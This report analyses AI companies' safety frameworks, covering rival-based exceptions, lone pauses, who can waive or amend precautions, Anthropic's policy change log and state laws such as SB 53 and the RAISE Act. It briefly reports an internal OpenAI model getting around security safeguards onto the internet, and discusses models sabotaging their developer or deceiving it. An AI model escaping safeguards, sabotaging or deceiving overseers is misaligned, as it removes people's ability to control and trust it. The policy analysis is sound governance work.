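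Anthropic calls the Roadmap a "forcing function", meaning that it is supposed to make people do work they would otherwise put off. Safety projects often need several departments to cooperate, sometimes setting back commercial work that seems more urgent. Staff who want to do a project can point to a published goal when they ask for people and money. If Anthropic misses a goal, it only has to explain itself and bear the embarrassment, so it can set goals it would be afraid to promise. One plan is to keep "eyes on everything" in its AI development by collecting logs of all critical work and using AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published description of how Claude should behave.

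Williams and Freund thought the Roadmap made it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans were realistic. They objected that Anthropic both sets the goals and judges its own progress, and suggested that it could at least commit to minimum staffing or investment for those goals. This would be a useful addition because Anthropic controls its own budget, so it could keep such a promise even if the research failed or a rival pulled ahead.

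Rivals can also raise Anthropic's standards, through the clause on matching a competitor's better safeguard at similar or lower cost. The baseline is what the competitor paid, so even an expensive safeguard can qualify if it wouldn't cost Anthropic much more.

Williams and Freund welcomed this clause and encouraged other companies to copy it. But even if they all did, one company would still have to take each precaution first. Companies also keep many details of their security secret, so the strong evidence that the clause requires may be hardest to get for the most expensive safeguards. And since Anthropic need not delay a model while it catches up, the clause affects how much effort it puts into safeguards more than when it releases models.

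### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI keeps its own safeguards as the default and allows itself an exception. OpenAI recognises that another developer might build or release a system at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. This could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that it has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if all of the following are true:

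- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are demanding. A rumour about a rival would not be enough, and OpenAI could not make the change quietly. But OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk or say how much more protective than the rival it must remain, and it has no stated duty to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves its own.

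Under a separate passage, OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards sufficiently minimize a risk, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". It looks at other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

OpenAI attaches none of the exception's conditions to this passage. As written, the group could find modest safeguards sufficient partly because dangerous models were already available elsewhere, and OpenAI would not have to confirm anything rigorously, announce that a rival had influenced the decision or remain more protective than that rival. On a stricter reading, the exception governs every reduction made because of a rival, and the baseline only helps the group estimate harm. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two passages fit together.

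Unlike the fixed 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biological threshold, this one moves as rivals release models.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's rule that matching other developers' security can suffice is looser than OpenAI's exception, which requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's. Google DeepMind's rule covers security and does not give the same permission for misuse safeguards.

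Meta's framework includes the comparison with rivals in its condition for pausing, through the word "uniquely", so the pause might never be triggered. This is the hardest of the four approaches for an outsider to notice in practice, because OpenAI would have to announce its exception, but Meta's clause would not apply if Meta decided that a model wasn't unique.

### How far safeguards could fall

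If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because a rival is careless, it must still remain more protective than that rival. If every company had the same clause, companies could lower their safeguards in response to one another, but none could become less protective than the developer that started the reductions. Their safeguards could still become much weaker than they were originally.

In a hypothetical industry, one careless company has a model with a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and four careful companies each have a model with a 0.5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.9%. If one careful company relaxes its safeguards until its model's risk is 1%, that chance rises to about 6.4%. The company might argue that an increase of half a percentage point is not meaningful.

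The other three can make the same argument, each starting from the new, higher total. When all four have relaxed to 1%, the total is about 7.8%. If they kept going until each was only slightly safer than the careless company, the total would approach 18.5%, about three times the original, and each could still truthfully say that it was more protective than the rival it had cited.

OpenAI's condition on overall risk should stop a series of small increases in risk long before the end, but whether it would depends on how companies measure them. If each company counts only the risk added by its own latest step, every step can pass. Measuring from a fixed date, like the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biological threshold, would show the combined effect.

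For some dangers, the example also overstates how much risk a second source adds. A person who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so strict filters elsewhere prevent fewer attacks while the careless company's model is available. Marginal reasoning is most persuasive in these cases. It is much less persuasive for AI systems that escape human control, because one company's carelessness does not make another company's escaped agents any less harmful. OpenAI's exception covers all its tracked areas without drawing this distinction, although OpenAI could draw it when judging the effect on overall risk.

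### When a lone pause would backfire

A small invented example shows what must be true for Anthropic's February argument about pausing to hold. In the example, a careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its only rival's model has a 4% chance. The chance that neither causes one is 0.99 × 0.96, or 95.04%, so the total risk is 4.96%.

If the careful company pauses permanently, the total risk falls to 4%. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the rival's risk above 4.96%, an increase of almost a quarter. If the careful company instead returns with better safeguards and a risk of 0.25%, the pause still lowers the total as long as the rival's risk stays below about 4.7%.

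The result depends heavily on how dangerous the company's own model is. If the careful company's risk were only 0.1%, an increase in the rival's risk from 4% to 4.1% would cancel the benefit of a permanent pause. If both companies started at 4%, the rival's risk would have to nearly double. So the argument against pausing alone is strongest for a company whose models are already safe, while a stopping condition matters most when a company has found a danger it cannot yet control.

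If a careful company pauses, the risk from its rival could plausibly rise or fall. The rival might win more customers, grow faster and feel less pressure to match anyone's safety practices, or it might feel less need to hurry. A pause could also alarm governments and other companies into acting. Williams and Freund thought that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled danger, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying a release would not get the same reaction.

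Karnofsky doubted that the signal would work. He expected a long period in which a company could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. A company that paused alone during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic applied protections to Opus 4 without having shown that the danger was real, which gives his worry some support.

### The evidence so far

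A company that slows down loses ground to its rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged this disadvantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

There is much less evidence that falling behind rivals makes the world more dangerous. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not arisen. The danger also depends on a careless developer being close to the lead. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic made the milder argument that a lone pause would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. If Anthropic paused, the new leader might well be OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Both have safety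 frameworks, and OpenAI's has a firmer halt clause than Anthropic's.

Several companies have now slowed down in practice, which offers a partial test. OpenAI paused some training in August and, as Lotz reported, delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and onto the internet. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January to better protect their weights and improve their alignment. No incident had forced the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

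Constantin also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which delayed some launches. Constantin said the company was also moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards work, after moving dozens of others in recent months.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, announced a significant delay about three months after OpenAI's pause. This counts against a simple version of Anthropic's argument, in which competitors exploit every pause. But OpenAI's pause may not have caused Anthropic's delay, because both companies had seen the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei had publicly urged every developer to act as if the incident had been its own. Google DeepMind did not appear to be slowing down. The day before Amodei's announcement, it credited AI self-improvement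 for a leap in its Gemini models.

The delays were also short, while the rewrite of the RSP was about avoiding long ones. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week pretraining delay would slow progress towards dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thought the model behind this estimate somewhat underestimated the effect. If he is roughly right, the effect was so small that we can't learn much from it about what a pause of a year or more would do.

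A careful company may also be able to make its rivals safer by staying at the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail". He calls this a race to the top. If this works, a company that pauses gives up some of its power to make its rivals safer, which could raise the risk they pose.

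This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and rivals' behaviour could have other causes. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that companies under the same regulatory pressure might have adopted similar safety frameworks anyway. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) responds to that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's lead draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". In the invented example, he thinks the careful company's own risk is far above 1%.

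### Critics who would put absolute risk first

Some critics argue that rivals' behavior should not decide which precautions a developer takes. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing down a little is not enough and that the driver has to stop. On this view, a developer cannot justify continuing by pointing to a rival that is moving faster.

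Lifland wants developers to prevent existentially dangerous AI until they know with high confidence how to build it safely. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. But if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

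An absolute standard also has a practical advantage, because a company can test its own models but has to guess at much of what its rivals do in private. The company also has a stake in what it concludes about them. Williams and Freund warned that keeping the old pause commitment and then using the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it was more honest to drop the commitment openly. Their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, but it improved after they studied the new reports and goals. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding similar transparency.

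Anthropic keeps absolute risk in its reporting even though it no longer promises to hold it at an acceptable level. Anthropic undertakes to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the industry's total. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must also report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
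- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models in use or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

This makes it harder to use a careless rival as a silent excuse, although the reader still depends on Anthropic's account of that rival.

### Rules that bind every developer

If collective action is the problem, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds everyone. Williams and Freund told Anthropic in early 2026 that by its own logic it should be pushing harder for regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June for binding rules that would let the authorities block or reverse the release of a frontier model that failed to meet high safety standards. OpenAI took a similar position that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted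 its view that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules.

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on July 28, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. These numbers indicate how widely staff share the concern, but they don't measure how rivals would respond if one company paused alone.

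In September, Amodei took up the statement's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that current models are far more informative, and an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and made the other two steps depend on others. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and need government support.

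His November essay proposed a US law built on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block releases, training runs and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
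4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. The law would pace the frontier itself, so that capabilities did not run ahead of safety and security.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep the benefits of AI and prevent authoritarian states from building it first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

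Common rules would spare a careful company most of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, because its rivals would have to slow down too. Anthropic's voluntary version of the fourth principle illustrates how much difference common rules make. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

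Häggström found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Lifland judged it less harshly. He estimated that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that Anthropic's wait could matter more than its six-week training delay.

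Other critics distrust the company making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, so his rules would hurt smaller competitors. That is a fair concern about how to design a law, and Anthropic's policy already recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would apply to the companies with the most capable models.

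Any shared limit also needs a way to detect cheating. Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead (Quartz, 2026). Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this at companies in democratic countries. He has no equivalent yet for China, and proposes cooperation on safety alongside continued export controls. Lifland thinks this leaves the largest gap in the plan. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

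## Who can approve, waive or rewrite a precaution

How firmly a required precaution binds a company depends on the easiest way to avoid it. The people in charge of a framework can judge that the company has met the requirement, use an exception in the text, or change the text. OpenAI set three demanding conditions for lowering its safeguards when a rival is careless, but they don't apply if it rewrites the framework instead.

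### One decision inside each company

Suppose a new model has crossed a threshold and the product team wants to release it next week, but the safety staff think its misuse filters are too weak.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend stronger filters, but it cannot require them. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has final authority within the group. A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision, but OpenAI can proceed with a release without waiting for the committee's approval.

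OpenAI would publish its reasons for a major release, possibly with redactions, but it does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, so they might notice if leadership had gone against it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide. They must promptly share their decision on each Risk Report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither normally has to approve it. The public might not learn about weaker filters for months, because Anthropic promises to describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards in the next Risk Report.

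The process is stricter if marginal risk plays a "major role" in Anthropic's case for going ahead, for example if it argues that its model adds little risk because rivals already sell models with weaker filters. The board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report. But Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major. It is also unclear whether a model ready for release between two Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, would have to wait for the next one to be approved.

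Google DeepMind's current framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". A late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists the three councils that version 2.0 gave as examples: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Version 2.0 did not specify which council would prevail if they disagreed.

The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI below rely mainly on the institute's comparison.

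| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who outside learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board | The public, through redacted launch disclosures |
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not named in the RSP | The public, through redacted Risk Reports |
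| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | The same experts | The same two officers, with the approval of the board and the trust | The board or the trust can refuse approval | The public, with an added comparison with rivals |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | "The appropriate governance function" | Not named | Government authorities, when a model reaches a critical level |
| Meta | Research and product teams, sometimes with a review group | An unnamed leadership team | Not named | Readers of its model cards and research papers |
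| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | Not named | Not named | The public and outside reviewers, with possible redactions |

xAI's numerical limits are easy to check, but the company also has a way around them. It argues that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. The Future of Life Institute took this to mean that a bad result might not automatically stop a release.

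### Who can change the text

OpenAI decides on changes to its framework much as it decides on releases. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, then leadership decides. The people who must follow a rule can therefore also loosen it, unless the board intervenes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can only propose changes, which the board must approve. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must be consulted but cannot veto them.

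Anthropic keeps past versions of its policy online, along with a change log, so outsiders can check whether amendments have made the policy stricter or looser. The table below sorts the main changes since version 1. A change is "stricter" if it adds a duty, a threshold or a check on Anthropic, and "looser" if it removes one or makes it easier to satisfy.

| Version | Stricter | Looser | Clarifying |
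|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic must show that models are far from each threshold; new threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests after six months of improvements, up from three; no fixed testing budget or sixfold buffer; ability to self-replicate no longer triggers stronger safeguards; outcomes replace listed ASL-3 controls; no ASL-2 protection against distillation; lighter requirements for internal and trusted use | "ASL" now refers only to safeguards |
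| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; Frontier Safety Roadmap; outside review in some cases; new threshold for misaligned systems | No commitment to pause; security against state attackers becomes a recommendation; no threshold for automating an entry-level researcher; no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons | None |
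| 3.1, April 2026 | None | None | What doubling the pace of progress means; Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews; the trust must approve reviewers | None | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold covers weapons comparable to COVID-19 | The same threshold requires a model that can replace rare specialists | None |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists | Progress must also double its fastest past pace; full Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance; reports can omit the latest 30 days | Several outside reviewers can divide a report |

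This gives 12 stricter changes, 16 looser ones and 5 clarifications. These totals depend on how finely one divides the changes, and they count the loss of the pause the same as a 30-day reporting gap, so the subjects of the changes are more informative. Since February 2026, Anthropic has mainly tightened its rules on reporting and oversight (six of eight stricter changes) and loosened those on thresholds, security and stopping (six of eight looser changes).

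Some entries are debatable. Replacing listed controls with required outcomes could make a policy stricter if those outcomes are demanding enough. Anthropic would probably call dropping the self-replication trigger a correction, because it no longer believed that models at that level needed ASL-3 safeguards. On the other hand, Anthropic acknowledged that its clarification of the research threshold in version 3.1 involved "some substantive changes".

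Anthropic's change log describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite, so the entries for that version draw on Williams and Freund's analysis. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy of why Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from it.

Version 3.4 also differs from version 2.2 in smaller ways that Anthropic did not list in the log. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to inform the board and the trust before a release. Under version 3.4, they do so promptly after approving a Risk Report. Version 3.4 also drops Anthropic's promise to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

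Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold at a convenient time. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It removed the threshold two weeks later. The timing may be a coincidence, since the rewrite of its framework had been under way for about a year. Anthropic also voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it no longer had to determine whether later models had reached the threshold.

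### The security change of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic dropped the requirement that those protections stop theft by "sophisticated" insiders. It defined these as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. ASL-3 security still had to stop other employees, criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies.

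Anthropic based the change on how it expected each danger to arise. For basic chemical and biological weapons, it argued that jailbreaks were more likely than theft of the model to lead to mass misuse. For a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, its main worry was that the model itself would sabotage Anthropic from the inside, which could happen without any theft.

Critics found the timing suspicious because Anthropic had little reason to lower the standard just before first applying it if it already met the old one. They also pointed out that hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineers may struggle to stop the criminals the standard still covers. Anthropic did not disclose how many employees had the relevant access, so outsiders could not tell whether the exclusion covered a handful of people or most of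 the technical staff.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, gave some support to both sides in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He recalled that some staff had thought ASL-3 security was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had assumed a lower standard. He considered the higher standard unrealistic in the time available. His account makes it more likely that Anthropic would have failed a strict reading of the old rule, but also suggests that the rule needed clarifying.

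None of this proves a breach. The policy allowed interim measures while Anthropic finished its safeguards, and *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) described the launch under ASL-3 as a proactive decision. But in the change log Anthropic defends only the new standard and does not say whether it had met the old one, which was the critics' main question.

A change in March 2025 caused a similar dispute. Anthropic had originally promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it dropped the requirement, less than two months before releasing Opus 4, to define the next level's tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) complained that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. Version 2.2 described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but left the details of the safeguards to "a future update".

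### Whether dropping the pause broke a promise

The two sides in the dispute over the February 2026 changes agree that Anthropic's board approved version 3.0, that the company announced it publicly, and that the previous version had set out a procedure for making changes. They disagree about whether following that procedure was enough.

In version 2.2 of the old RSP, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, went further in an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). When someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, he answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

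Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not give in to a temptation he foresaw. Habryka said employees also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on the pledge, and he thinks Anthropic should lose some of their trust for abandoning it, even if it was right to do so. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept the pledge whatever the consequences, and he thinks announcing the change early showed "higher integrity" than quietly breaking the pledge later. He compares the episode to an earlier one in which, he says, Anthropic did nothing to correct the belief that it would not push the frontier of AI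 capabilities. He would now call the company's plans intentions rather than commitments. He expects Anthropic to cite its rivals as a reason to go ahead almost regardless of the risk, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever takes a long pause at significant cost.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, raised the related objection that people want commitments so that they can rely on them when circumstances become unfavourable. He argued that Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of this commitment to recruit safety-minded staff, dismiss critics and promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation.

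Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and had specifically warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not go back on its commitments. But he wanted people to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening was dishonourable. He also denied that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, since he had started pushing for this change in February 2025 and it took a year. He thought that waiting until a pause was imminent would have sent other companies a worse signal.

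Karnofsky's defence also cited the angry reaction as a reason to avoid binding commitments. Mowshowitz objected that the prospect of such anger had given the company a reason to keep the old ones. A company that avoids commitments because people might hold it to them removes the main way of enforcing a voluntary policy.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, and had not promised that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded the most. He wrote that the company's early text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than later proved justified. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. He also noted that no version of the RSP had made clear what a "commitment" was.

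Anthropic seems to have acted within the text of its policy but still broken a promise in the ordinary sense, at least to the people its employees had reassured. It used its general power to amend the policy rather than version 2.2's exception for careless rivals, which would have required it to acknowledge the overall danger and press for regulation. The general power carried no such conditions. A careful reader of version 2.2 could reasonably have expected the narrow exception to govern a change made because of competition.

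### Making a precaution harder to waive

If Anthropic had been required to publish any loosening of its precautions 60 days before it took effect, the old security standard would still have applied when Opus 4 came out in May 2025. Anthropic would have had to meet it, use an interim measure or delay the release. None of the three leading companies promises a notice period like this, and Anthropic has moved slightly in the other direction. It used to promise to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.4 also allows publication on the same day.

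Karnofsky's experience suggests that a notice requirement may leave a company stuck with a rule it has found to be harmful. Notice could be required only for changes that loosen a duty, with an emergency exception that the board must approve. The company could still correct mistakes, but it could not easily lower a standard just before a particular model had to meet it.

Anthropic could also require outside approval for amendments that loosen the policy. The trust can already block a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, and Anthropic could extend that power to these amendments. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust offers much protection, given its membership and Anthropic's past actions. Williams and Freund suggest the simpler step of requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual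 outside review of whether it follows the RSP's main procedures, but a bad amendment that the board had properly approved would pass that review.

Redlines, which are copies of a document with every edit marked, make changes harder to hide. As of May 2026, Anthropic listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its safety framework, but none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, but Anthropic could publish a table showing what happened to each old requirement.

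Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company met a standard before changing it. Anthropic lets them report possible violations anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer must also go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person who complained from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In February 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations.

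OpenAI's employees can report concerns under a separate company policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible violations. The Future of Life Institute found no reporting channel or protection against retaliation in Google DeepMind's or Meta's framework, though either company could have such rules elsewhere. xAI's framework cites a whistleblower policy that lets staff alert government agencies to imminent threats to public safety.

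In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to release information periodically about internal reports of possible violations, but version 3.4 says only that the company "may" give public notice of a confirmed and serious violation. Anthropic also promised in version 2.2 to give staff a way to raise any issue with the policy, including the overall level of risk, and it has not repeated that promise. This matters for amendments because an employee who thinks a properly approved change is dangerous has no violation to report. Anthropic still promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

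## Where law makes a precaution mandatory

A company that can rewrite its safety framework can drop almost any precaution in it. How far a law prevents this depends on whether it requires the company to publish a framework, to follow the one it has published, or to meet a standard set by someone else.

Suppose a developer's safety framework says that it tests whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the law only requires publication, the developer must make that commitment public but doesn't have to run the tests. If the law also requires the developer to follow its framework, it must run them. It could still run poor tests, or delete the commitment before its next model, unless the law sets a testing standard independent of the framework.

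California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but let the developers decide almost all of its content. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to setting an outside standard, although companies still define much of what that standard means.

| | California, SB 53 | EU Code, safety and security chapter | New York, RAISE Act |
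|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" | Same size limits as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Publish it | Yes | A summary, "as necessary"; the full text goes to the regulator | Yes, "in detail" |
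| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meet an outside standard | No | Partly: state-of-the-art methods, and acceptable risk before going ahead | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Date | January 1, 2026 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
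| Limit on weakening it | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Stay at least "state-of-the-art"; explain each change in a changelog | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. SB 53 does not set a threshold, prescribe a safeguard or require anyone to hold back a model. A developer could address safeguards by writing that its executives weigh the evidence and decide which ones to use.

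California deliberately limited what its law requires. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and an analysis for the California Legislature called its successor "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

SB 53 also does little to stop a developer from weakening its framework. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, but it doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had been its legal framework, California would have required Anthropic only to publish the new version and its reasons, which Anthropic did anyway.

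With 30 days to publish a change, a company could also delete a halt clause on Monday, resume training on Tuesday and publish the deletion four weeks later. It would be unclear whether the company had broken the law in the meantime, because the statute doesn't specify whether an unpublished amendment counts as part of "its own frontier AI framework".

Some other duties in SB 53 are firmer because they don't depend on what a company chose to write. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must also give staff who work on the risk of critical incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers, with monthly updates on the investigation. The Future of Life Institute had found no reporting channel in Google DeepMind's or Meta's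 framework, so the law fills that gap for large developers.

All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. To meet the definition, an incident mostly has to hurt someone or cause a catastrophe. If a model broke into another company without injuring anyone, the incident would usually count only if the model had also deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

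New York copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. It needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could demand more detail without passing another law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this puts the state in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law.

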